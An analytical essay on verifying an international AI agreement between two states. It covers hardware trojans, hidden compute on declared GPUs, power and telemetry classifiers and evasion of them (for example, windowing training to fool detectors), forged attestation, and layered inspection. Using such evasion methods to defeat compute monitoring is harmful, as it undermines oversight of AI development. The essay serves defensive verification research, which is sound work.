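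|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | About 36 hours |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. They were cautiously optimistic and expected cleaner rooms, better microscopes and better software to improve the results.

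Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images and found that better microscopes would solve only part of the problem. Their software caught every change that Moos had made. But some cells with different functions looked the same from the back because they had identical patterns of vias, the vertical connections between layers. There were five such pairs at 28 nanometres, one each at 90 and 40, and none at 65. In most pairs the two cells had opposite functions, such as passing on a signal and inverting it.

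They then tested what an attacker could do with such pairs in a 28-nanometre layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Replacing two cells made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture the altered chip.

Designers can avoid look-alike cells in security-critical circuits, and Dorschel and colleagues expect this to add little area and reduce speed only slightly. Some types of electron microscopy can also reveal doping, though imaging a whole chip this way would be expensive. X-ray imaging can leave the chip intact, but the sharpest methods need a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. These defences all assume an attacker who only swaps one standard cell for another. Dorschel and colleagues believe no practical defence exists against a factory that is free to change anything.

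A's GPUs are much harder to inspect than any of these chips. TSMC makes the H100 on a 4-nanometre-class process, and neither study examined chips made on a process below 28 nanometres. Four sets of cells are also too few to predict how many look-alikes a newer process would have, especially since the 65-nanometre set had none.

Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to image just under one square millimetre of a 28-nanometre chip. At that speed, one microscope would need roughly 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, to image a chip of about 800 square millimetres. Smaller features would also need sharper images. If the H100 has about 20 billion logic gates, the false-alarm rate at 28 nanometres would produce almost five million false alarms.

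A state could buy more microscopes and automate most of the checking, so cost does not rule this out. The bigger difficulty is that inspection destroys the chip. B would have to examine a random sample and infer that the rest were sound. If a fraction f of the GPUs contain a trojan and B destroys n of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of A's 10,000 GPUs had a trojan, B would have to destroy about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one, assuming the microscope detected every trojan. If it missed half, as it did with the replaced cells at 28 nanometres, B would have to destroy about 600. A trojan in every GPU would be much easier to catch, so a careful cheat would put it in only a few.

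### The search for electronics that two rivals can trust

Nuclear arms control faced this problem decades earlier. Before a country dismantles a warhead under an agreement, an inspector wants to confirm that the object is a real warhead. Measuring its radiation could prove this, but would also reveal secrets about its design. Researchers therefore proposed information barriers, devices that measure the radiation and display only a pass or a fail. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged it.

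Work on trusted radiation measurement devices for verifying the dismantlement of nuclear weapons began in the United States in the late 1980s. Later projects involved Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and then Britain and Norway. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) concludes that after thirty years no device had satisfied both sides at once, and attributes this to a lack of trust in the electronics.

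Their solution was to use a processor designed before anyone had imagined such an inspection device, so its makers could hardly have planned a backdoor for it. They built a prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists have since mapped the processor's whole circuit.

The prototype sorts the radiation into twelve energy bands and compares the counts with those from a reference object:

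χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Mᵢ is the measured count in band i, and Tᵢ is the reference count. A high total means that the objects differ. Kütt and Glaser tested the prototype on small laboratory radioactive sources, not warheads. They measured a matching source and a slightly different one 150 times each, taking two to three minutes per measurement, and the prototype clearly separated the two.

Even the 6502 processor would need checking, because a manufacturer still produces it and a host could supply a new, altered chip in place of an old one. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into X-ray microscopy and ways to prove the age of the parts.

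No vintage processor could run a modern AI model, and an H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as a 6502. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system." The overview recommends that researchers stop pursuing AI chips that both rivals trust, and instead have each side check results on its own hardware. Kütt and Glaser's approach could still work for small, fixed tasks, such as comparing two hashes.

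### What open designs settle

A root of trust is much smaller than a GPU, and several projects have published complete designs for one. OpenTitan began as a design for a separate security chip, while Caliptra is a block that a maker builds into a larger chip. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for the guarantee processor that would monitor an AI chip.

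With an open design, both states can examine how the root of trust starts, protects its keys and signs reports. They can test it, prove that parts of it are correct, and agree that the published version contains no backdoor. In a dispute like the one over the H20, NVIDIA could show its accusers the published design, though only for that part of the chip.

But neither state can tell from the published files what the factory built. Dorschel and colleagues subverted Ibex, the processor used in OpenTitan, by replacing two cells. Such an attack would leave the processor's public source code unchanged. An open design also doesn't change who can certify keys. If the maker builds the open block into a GPU, the maker still decides how to connect it to the rest of the GPU, whose design remains closed.

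For the GPUs that A would use today, condition 5 therefore depends on assurances from NVIDIA and TSMC. The two states could do better by putting an open root of trust on a separate small chip. They could have it made with an older process, at a feature size where Puschner and colleagues found every change, and keep look-alike cells out of the design. Each state could then pick chips at random and image them under a microscope, which would destroy the chips and take a day or two for each. The factory could still hide a change in the doping. The small chip could report only what it received from the GPU, so both states would still have to decide how far to trust the GPU itself.

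## Accounting for all the computing in a data centre

Even if every report from State A's data centre were genuine and current, State B would know what each protected workload did but nothing about any other workload. To test condition 6, B needs what Gloria Z describes as an upper limit on the computing that the declarations leave out, whether it runs on chips unknown to B or on known GPUs whose work is partly hidden.

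### What a perfect report leaves out

NVIDIA's protected mode is optional, so A's staff can switch it off. If A's hypervisor starts a second CVM, the approved program cannot detect it, because the isolation that protects each CVM also hides it from the other.

Demanding a report from every GPU on B's list would help, because A could not assign a GPU to a second CVM while the approved one held it. But A could switch GPUs between the two. If A withdrew each of the 10,000 GPUs from the approved CVM "for maintenance" for 14 minutes a day, about 1 per cent of the time, and staggered the breaks, about 100 GPUs would be free for other work at any moment. The approved program could log each interruption, but B would have to decide which ones were real faults.

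### How much hidden computing matters

Gloria Z uses a round figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for each GPU, and compares the result with a strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft agreement. If A hides 1% of its GPUs:

100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

That assumes the GPUs never wait for data. In real training runs they often do, and at 40% of full speed the same run would take about 290 days.

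| Hidden share of 10,000 GPUs | Time to 10²⁴ operations at full speed | At 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| 1% | 116 days | 290 days |
| 5% | 23 days | 58 days |

B can turn the calculation round to find the error it can tolerate. If the aim is to stop A from reaching the threshold within a year, the hidden share f must stay below:

f = 10²⁴ ÷ (N × R × u × T)

N is the number of GPUs, R is the number of operations per second each can perform, u is the fraction of full speed at which they run, and T is the number of seconds in a year. The answer is 0.8% at 40% of full speed and 0.3% at full speed, so B's accounts would have to be more than 99% complete.

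Even this is generous, because the limit is an absolute number of GPUs. About 80 GPUs running at 40% of full speed would reach the threshold in a year. If A owned a million GPUs across many sites, 80 would be 0.008% of the total. Faster chips would lower the limit, as would training methods that get more capability from the same computing.

### Counting operations on the chip

The most direct remedy is a meter in the GPU that counts its operations. B could work out how many operations each declared job needs, add them up and compare the total with the meter's reading. Ansari describes three designs.

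The cheapest design would adapt counters already in the H100, which track operations, instructions, and traffic to memory and other chips. These counters are meant for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware, so Ansari considers this design the weakest against a determined owner.

Another design spreads small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the block stops part of the chip when the allowance runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. But every block is exposed to someone who opens the chip.

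The remaining design leaves the counting to FlexHEG's guarantee processor. Ansari prefers this one for international verification, although it depends on FlexHEG's unproven enclosure.

Ansari found no working prototypes, so no one has measured how accurate any of these would be as a treaty meter or tested one against deliberate evasion. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years for development, and that it would take four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. B would also need to trust the maker of the meter, so condition 5 applies here too.

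### Finer counters and leaked secrets

A meter that detects hidden work can also leak information about the declared work. *CounterSEVeillance*, by Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues, demonstrated this on AMD server CPUs. Performance counters revealed which secret-dependent path a program in a CVM took, and properties of the numbers it was processing. TU Graz, the Austrian university where some of the team work, reports that they found 228 such counters visible on systems with AMD's protection. Cloud companies could switch the counters off, but they use them to monitor their own machines, and security software uses them to detect malicious programs.

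Intel's TDX switches counters off inside a confidential virtual machine, but *Telescope* bypassed this protection and recovered secrets. NVIDIA made a similar choice for its GPUs, so a verifier would have to accept a GPU that fails NVIDIA's attestation in order to use the H100's existing counters.

In these attacks, the host spies on a customer. A hosts its own data centre and already knows what its model is doing, so the readings endanger A only once B receives them. B would then have a stream of detailed measurements from the chips that hold A's weights.

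The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because accounting needs less detail than spying. *TEEcorrelate* (2025) proposes blurring the counters so that the host's reading stays within 1,024 of the true value. With this defence, three attacks that had taken 0.58 to 429 seconds took 1 to 776 days, and the estimated performance overhead was below 0.09%. An error of 1,024 would be negligible for a meter that counts 10¹⁵ operations a second. However, *TEEcorrelate* addresses CPUs, so someone would have to repeat the work on a GPU.

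*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes keeping the detail on the device, where the guarantee processor would check its own records automatically. If automatic checking was impossible, B's representative could examine the data in a room that A supervised and take away only what they remembered.

### Challenges to a GPU's speed and memory

B could avoid relying on any meter by giving the GPU a task and timing it. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, designed such challenges for a verifier who trusts neither the host nor the GPU. B sends a puzzle containing fresh random numbers and starts a clock. The GPU solves the puzzle and returns a hash of the answer. After n rounds, B compares the average time with a limit τ:

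(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) ÷ n ≤ τ

A GPU that is busy with other work should answer a puzzle late. Some puzzles require multiplying large matrices, which is most of what AI models do, and others require a long chain of steps that a GPU cannot do in parallel. Monfared and colleagues describe the timings as heuristic indicators, not proofs, and concede that some of the puzzles use considerable power. A could also pause its hidden work whenever a puzzle arrived, so B would have to send puzzles often, and each one would take time away from A's honest work.

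Memory is harder to free up at short notice. B could check that the approved model is in the GPU's memory by asking for a quick calculation on a randomly chosen part of the weights. B could then fill the remaining memory with random data, which A cannot compress, and ask A to return randomly chosen pieces of it. If all the responses arrive in time, the machine has no room for another model.

According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, reading a server's own main memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server adds one or two microseconds. A well-placed probe could in principle tell the two apart. The overview states that no demonstration from a point on the network is known, and lists red-teaming as work still to do. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks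 would take hours.

A server that only runs inference also needs spare memory. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, so a 397-gigabyte model leaves 243. The server uses much of that for conversations in progress, which change constantly, so B cannot fill the space with random data without stopping the service. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so the same space could hold a training run for a model of about 10 billion parameters. Memory challenges would therefore work best as an occasional check that a machine is empty, and would provide much weaker evidence about a machine that is serving users.

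### Telling training from inference by its power use

Training and inference use power differently. In inference, data passes forwards through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then an update to the weights. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, can detect the difference from power measurements without access to the model or the users' requests.

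Ansari reports that classifiers reached 95% accuracy on training runs of ten model types in a cooperative setting. In April 2026, Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against attempts at disguise, but two teams have since done so.

| Study | What it measured | Accuracy on undisguised work | Detection of disguises it had not seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that Ansari reviews | Power, network and chip activity | 95% | Not tested |
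| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine of the GPU's own readings, once a second | 98.2% | 43–87% for the hardest; at least 99.6% for training across several GPUs |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the GPU's power cable, ten million times a second | 97% | At least 99% for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth |

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models to test whether a classifier could detect hidden training. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. In the last round, the evader could inspect the previous classifier. For example, it placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows so neither looked like training. Such tricks got past the previous classifier up to 94% of the time. Retraining the classifier on a trick let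 it catch that trick every time, but A would not send B examples of its disguises to train on.

The classifier also wrongly flagged 3.06% of the honest 30-second windows. With 10,000 honest GPUs, that would be about 306 false alarms every 30 seconds. B could wait for repeated alarms from the same GPU, but that wouldn't help if the same few honest programs caused most of the errors.

The bigger weakness is that the GPU's own software supplies the readings. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold against a hardware owner only if the owner can neither forge nor replay the readings. To prevent this, they call for a tamper-resistant path to the readings, signatures from a key in the hardware, and secure boot for the monitoring software. B would then be checking the TEE with evidence that depends on much the same protections as the TEE itself.

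A probe outside the GPU avoids this. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cable of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of undisguised workloads, then 680 traces of disguised ones. The most effective disguise mixed inference with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, but it still left a short dip in power at each update. A rule based on this dip raised detection to at least 98%.

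The four methods of disguise also cut training speed by between 28% and 69%, so the 290-day run on 100 GPUs would take between 400 and 940 days. LoRA, the disguise that is hardest to detect, changes only a small part of a model, so it is poorly suited to training a powerful new model from scratch. But all these measurements come from a single GPU. To monitor a whole data centre, B would have to install thousands of probes in A's building and stop A from tampering with them.

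A has reasons to object to the probes too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that recovered the structure and even the weights of AI models from physical signals. Their own results suggest a compromise, in which A could insist on a filter that removes frequencies above about 20,000 cycles per second. Most of the useful signal lay below that level, and the classifier did almost as well when they kept only one in 256 samples. Somebody would first have to test what the remaining signal reveals.

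### How much work a power meter can miss

Because every operation uses energy, B could use the total energy to limit the amount of work, instead of using a classifier to look for a type of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work such a limit would still allow.

The cost of an operation varies widely. On an NVIDIA A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending on the number format and on the numbers themselves. Even if B knows the format, A can run its declared work on cheap numbers, let B assume expensive ones, and spend the difference on something else. The hidden work, as a fraction of the GPU's full capacity, is at most the smaller of two limits:

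energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔP ÷ (r_hidden × F)

time limit = (1 − h) × 2

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, and the r values are energy costs per operation. ΔP is the uncertainty about the power the GPU uses when idle, and F is its top speed. The factor of 2 is there because hidden work in a simpler 8-bit format can run twice as fast. The worst case is h = 0.42:

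0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

0.58 × 2 = 1.16

So in theory, the meter could miss hidden work equal to as much as 116% of what the GPU could do in the declared format. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the GPU's capacity without changing the energy total.

Extra assumptions reduce the maximum. It falls to 66% if the hidden work uses the 16-bit format common in training, and to 34% if B can re-run the declared work on its own hardware and knows the GPU's clock speed, which no deployed method can yet provide. It falls to 5.9% if the hidden work also uses as much energy as the two realistic AI workloads that were measured and the GPU is already warm.

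For a verifier who can tolerate between 0.3% and 0.8%, 5.9% is still far too much. If it applied to all 10,000 GPUs, A could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their result to a whole facility, and they took their energy readings from the chip. An external meter would add uncertainty about cooling and power conversion. A single meter for the building would do worse, because a hundred GPUs at 700 watts use 70 kilowatts out of 7 megawatts, and normal changes in workload could hide a difference that small.

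Another approach is to limit the network. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. This would make it hard for A to use thousands of GPUs together. It would not stop the run in the example, because 100 GPUs fit inside one group. Ansari adds that start-ups already train models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

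B could also record the network traffic and re-run samples of the declared work. Cankaya and colleagues argue that if enough samples match what A declared, A's machines had no time left for other work. Baker and colleagues note that such accounting also limits the computing A could use to fake its declarations.

Gloria Z hopes that several signals could work together even though each fails alone, because A would have to keep a false account consistent across all of them. That is plausible, but no one has published a measurement of how much hidden work a combination would miss. She lists completeness among the problems that have "no settled design". Condition 6 is unmet for a data centre that B knows about.

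### Chips outside the declaration

All these methods apply only to machines that B can find. For the rest, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. Several small sites can also train one model together. But few factories make advanced chips. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen in 2023 that could make chips on a process below 14 nanometres.

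A registry would give each chip an identity and track it from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. The registry would need to be extremely accurate, since 80 missing GPUs would fill only ten servers. It would also start incomplete, because A already owns chips that nobody registered when they were made.

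Between inspections, a chip could help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after t seconds means that the chip is no further away than:

d = c × t ÷ 2

Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that replies to a server within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. Using several servers in different directions narrows the area where the chip could be. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years, and considers software-based checks feasible in the near term. He reports no trial against an owner trying to cheat.

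A successful check would show that a GPU was in the right region, but not whether it was in A's declared data centre or a warehouse across the road, or what it was computing. The check also depends on the same secret key as attestation. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a chip's key can fake its location, since a small computer in the declared building could sign the replies while the GPU trained a model somewhere else. A custody endorsement from joint inspectors would be better evidence of where the chip was.

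## How much tamper resistance an agreement needs

No chip, seal or enclosure resists every attacker, so State B has to decide how much resistance is enough. Harack and colleagues note that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 achieved fairly high certainty, but only after years of negotiation and by focusing tightly on one kind of weapon. To gain certainty, states spend money and accept delays and security risks, and at some point more certainty isn't worth it.

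B can settle for less if it only has to make cheating a bad bet for State A, rather than make it impossible.

### An adversary who fears detection

Cryptographers have a model of this kind of opponent, from work on how parties who distrust each other can compute something together, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private inputs. Earlier researchers mostly assumed either a semi-honest opponent, who follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, or a malicious one, who will do anything. Protection against malicious opponents was usually too slow to be practical.

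Aumann and Lindell (2009), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed an opponent in between. A covert adversary will break any rule, but does not want anyone to catch it. They thought that this described many commercial, political and diplomatic settings. Their definition includes a number ε between 0 and 1, the deterrence factor. If a cheating strategy would succeed with probability p, the honest parties must catch the cheater with a probability of at least:

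ε × p

Cheating can still succeed, but it always carries a known risk of being caught. In one protocol, one party prepares ten encrypted copies of a program and the other opens nine of them, chosen at random. Someone who doctors a single copy escapes detection only if that copy is the one left unopened, so the chance of catching them (the deterrence factor) is about 0.9. This check takes far less computation than protection against a malicious opponent.

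*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as a working paper in June 2026, applies the same idea to treaties. A will not cheat if:

d × C > G

d is the chance of detection, C is A's loss if it is detected, and G is what A expects to gain. An openly hostile attacker can keep trying until an attack works, but a covert attacker loses as soon as B notices one attempt. B can therefore add imperfect checks until A's expected loss from an attempt exceeds its expected gain.

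Aumann and Lindell also define a stricter version, in which a cheater who is caught gains nothing. They compare the weaker version to letting a bank robber keep the money. Most AI agreements would resemble the weaker version, because A would keep any model it had trained secretly, even if it were caught. Harack and colleagues describe a partial remedy for declared data centres. Hardware would encrypt A's finished model with one key from each state, and B would release its key only after checking the model.

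### What 300 inspections can find

Suppose A has altered 1% of its 10,000 GPUs so that they produce false reports. As with hardware trojans, examining 300 GPUs at random gives B about a 95% chance of finding at least one, if every examination works. If examining an altered GPU reveals the alteration only with probability s, the chance is:

1 − (1 − f × s)ⁿ

Here f is the share of GPUs that A has altered, and n is the number that B examines. If an examination finds an alteration only half the time, the result is:

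1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

So even a rather poor examination gives B a good chance of catching A. To deter A, A's loss from being caught would have to be about 1.3 times its expected gain, instead of 1.05 times. B can also visit more than once. A forbidden training run on 100 GPUs would take about 290 days, and three independent visits in that time, each with a 78% chance of catching A, would together have a 99% chance.

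This is the best argument for accepting imperfect tamper evidence, but it assumes that examinations fail independently of one another. If A has a method of alteration that B's instruments cannot detect, every examination will miss it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that A has such a method, and that B's examinations otherwise always work. The chance of detection is then about 48%, and more inspections cannot raise it above 50%.

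| What A has done | Chance that 300 examinations find it |
|---|---|
| Altered 1% of GPUs; every examination works | 95% |
| Altered 1%; each examination works half the time | 78% |
| Altered 1%; even odds that no examination can work | 48% |
| Altered 0.1%; every examination works | 26% |
| Altered 80 GPUs out of a million; every examination works | 2.4% |

The last row matters because 80 GPUs could finish the same run in a year, however many others A owns. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, B would have to examine about 3.7% of all the GPUs, which is 370 out of 10,000 but 37,000 out of a million. That would be affordable if inspectors only had to look at seals. If they had to destroy each GPU to examine it under a microscope, 37,000 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $1.1 billion.

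### How deterrence can fail

A can build a copy of the inspected system, secretly test attacks on it, and use only those that pass every examination it knows about. This makes B's 50% chance of spotting an alteration look optimistic, because A would never use the methods that B could spot. The overview argues that a rehearsed attack must still get past every layer of defence at once, every time A uses it. It also suggests storing evidence so that B can re-examine it later with better software, which A could not have practised against. B could also keep some of the sampled chips and re-examine them later with better methods.

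A can also blame a damaged seal on an accident. Suppose ordinary wear damages the seals on 1% of honest GPUs, so B expects about three damaged seals among 300. If A has altered 1% of the GPUs and each alteration damages a seal, B expects about six. If B raises the alarm at six or more, it will catch A only about 55% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest A about 8% of the time. If half the alterations leave no mark, the chance of catching A falls to about 30%. One commenter on the overview adds that a patient cheat could stay within the normal range of errors until B learns to ignore the alarms.

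The original cryptographic model has a similar weakness, because an honest party that catches the other side cheating cannot prove it to anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model so that catching a cheat produces a certificate that can persuade outsiders. A broken seal is much weaker evidence, because A could claim that B's inspector broke it.

The two states would therefore have to measure the normal rate of faults before the agreement starts, and decide what happens when B finds more. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly burdensome responses: requests for clarification, focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. These would give B options between ignoring a broken seal and ending the agreement.

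A more basic problem is that one successful method may work on every chip of the same design. Ansari argues that even a state could not realistically probe or edit thousands of chips one by one, and considers supply-chain sabotage the greater danger because it could affect a whole production run. But cheating does not always require altering thousands of chips. With one key taken from a spare CPU, as in TEE.fail, A could forge reports without leaving a physical trace on any declared machine.

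Deterrence also depends on how much A expects to gain. If A thought a secret training run would give it a decisive lead, it might accept near-certain detection, as long as B found out too late to respond. According to the overview, any consequences have to arrive in time. Researchers who broadly accept these points still disagree about what the two states should build.

### Putting the protection into new accelerators

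The most ambitious plan is to design AI chips whose guarantees hold even when a state owns the chips. Baker and colleagues say this would require openly published and heavily tested designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, a way to compare finished chips with their designs, and adoption by the leading chip makers.

On-chip features are attractive because a chip can record its own code and data directly, while any outside device has to infer them from traffic or power use. This precision is valuable if B's accounts have to be more than 99% complete. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features might even let B verify compliance with rules on small-scale uses of powerful models, which outside sensors could easily miss.

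New chips could also block forbidden work. B would then have much less to fear from a secret data centre, because the chips inside it would have the same limits. Reports from A's declared machines cannot give B that assurance. Only a few companies make leading AI chips, so a few decisions could put this design in most new data centres.

Developing the hardest mechanisms would take too long for an agreement that states need soon. Ansari estimates six to eight years or more, so work that started now would finish in 2032 at the earliest. By about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic forecast, or 2036 in the optimistic one, chip manufacturing will have spread too widely for a few governments to impose a design on everyone.

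Existing chips would also stay in use. NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing that many would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. If someone found a flaw in the replacements, the states might have to pay again.

More time would not solve the problem of trusting the maker either. A chip that can refuse work also gives power to whoever controls its licences. Baker and colleagues suggest that A could issue its own licences through a few chips that B monitors, so that B would see every licence but could not block any. This would ease A's fear of a remote shutdown, but it would leave enforcement to diplomacy.

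The two states could use today's TEEs to rehearse this plan by reviewing code, agreeing on expected measurements and approving updates. They would learn which steps cause disputes, but B should not treat the resulting reports as proof that A has complied.

### Tamper-evident chips in inspected buildings

Ansari argues that tamper-proof chips are too much to demand, and distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies mostly look for weaknesses in software. Well-funded groups outside government can also disturb a chip's voltage or measure its power use. Against both, the chip only has to make cheating more expensive than obeying the rules. A state can edit the circuit itself, so the aim should be to make the attack leave evidence.

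Baker and colleagues reach a similar standard. They want secure boot to be at least tamper-evident, backed by random inspections, and do not want B to rely on it alone. They propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | A's chips sign records of their own work | Untrusted suppliers, and flaws that are hard to repair |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange | Full coverage needs redesigned network hardware |
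| Analogue sensors | Power and other readings are compared with the declared work, and trusted computers re-run samples of it | Limited precision |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations and regularly meet B's representatives | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| Interviews | B questions staff on agreed topics | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | B uses its own spies and intercepts | Hard for other countries to check |

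A complete layer would check that A's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres do nothing else, and that no hidden data centres exist. Baker and colleagues warn that a sensible cheater would attack whichever of these checks is weakest. For example, three excellent ways to check the declared work would not help B if B could not find hidden data centres.

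If three layers each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and fail independently, together they have a chance of:

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

The layers that rely on people are especially likely to fail independently of the technical ones. To tamper with chips, A needs people to find the weakness, open the machines and hide the damage, and it then needs AI developers to use the chips. Any of these people might reveal what A is doing, and there could be many of them, since OpenAI credited 287 people for work on GPT-4 and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. But A could use a small, closely watched team, and it will need fewer people as AI does more of the work.

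The model for this is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to Ansari, the agency combines accounts of declared material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. Baker and colleagues add that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, which supports the case for several layers of verification.

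Ansari also describes the limits of the comparison. Nuclear material is radioactive, so border guards can detect it, but a smuggled GPU gives off no such signal. The nuclear system took decades to build, while AI is changing much faster. The IAEA also depends on the consent of member states and cannot shut down a facility. Another difference for TEEs is that A can copy a chip's key without removing the original, so the theft leaves no gap in the accounts as stolen uranium would.

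The main objection is that A has to let foreigners into some of its most valuable buildings. Harack and colleagues answer that most ways of making hardware tamper-evident would not affect A's security, and that A could escort inspectors and agree in advance on what they may examine. This answer is persuasive for seals and cameras, but less so for interviews with staff who know A's secrets. Several of the technical layers also still need to be built and tested, so B cannot yet assume that each would catch half of all violations.

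A weak TEE is quite useful in this arrangement. B could accept reports only from listed machines in guarded racks, so a key taken from a spare CPU elsewhere would not help A. To forge a report, A would have to tamper with a listed machine in front of the cameras, or have copied its keys before the inspectors arrived. The risk of earlier copying is a strong reason to guard new machines from delivery, and to create fresh keys under supervision where the hardware allows it.

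### Re-running the work on each side's own computers

Instead of relying on an AI chip that both rivals trust, the overview would record what goes in and out of A's servers and check samples of the work later on other computers:

1. Network taps on the cables hash all the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. B receives the hashes but none of the data.
2. A keeps the data. It also computes the same hashes itself, so it can see that the taps have sent B nothing else.
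3. B picks some of the hashes at random. A must deliver the matching data to an isolated room inside its own data centre. If the data is missing or does not match, A fails the test.
4. Computers supplied by A, by B and by a third party each repeat the work and compare their results.
5. If the results agree, both states receive a short verdict. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation starts.

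The hashes prevent A from changing its account later by swapping the data. Cankaya and colleagues have designed taps for every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. Both states need to trust only simple parts, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres, which an inspector can check under a microscope.

B's computers also need fast AI chips, which may come from a maker that B distrusts. Under the overview's proposal, such a chip would do the heavy arithmetic without receiving the answer A has claimed. A small, simple device that B trusts would then compare the two answers. A sabotaged chip could still calculate wrongly, but it could not copy A's answer to make a false claim look true.

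The main advantage of this plan is speed, because it works with the GPUs that A already has. The overview's target is installation in weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Harack and colleagues think that separate verification devices might take as little as several months of focused effort. The devices would do one narrow job, so the two states could build them together using older manufacturing methods. In Harack and colleagues' version, the checking happens in a neutral data centre that the two states build and guard together.

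The overview describes zero-knowledge proofs as a hoped-for eventual replacement for the isolated room. Such a proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data behind it. The published speed for a model with 13 billion parameters is about 803 seconds per proof. At that speed, ten GPUs could produce about 1,100 proofs a day. If all of them passed, B could be 95% confident that less than 0.28% of requests broke the rules. But in the example of 200,000 GPUs, 0.28% is the work of 560 GPUs. These proofs also use whole numbers, and nobody has yet found a practical way to make them reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding errors.

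Rounding matters for ordinary re-runs too, because chips can give slightly different answers when they add the same numbers in a different order. A commenter on the overview argued that exact repetition would force A to freeze or rebuild all its software. Its author replied that the main inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that A would only have to record details such as the software version and how many requests it processed together. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it. So for now, the plan is more convincing for a data centre that should only run inference, like the one A has declared.

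A could also try to smuggle data past the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. According to the overview, such signals are unlikely to be blocked completely, so the goal is to keep them below a few thousand bits per second. Baker and colleagues add that placing taps between individual AI chips would require changes to closely guarded hardware, while taps further away capture less data.

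This plan still needs tamper protection, because guards would have to watch B's taps in A's building. But a small tap is far easier to protect than a 700-watt GPU, and inspectors could replace a tap at short notice and take the old one to a laboratory. The plan does not cover data centres that B does not know about.

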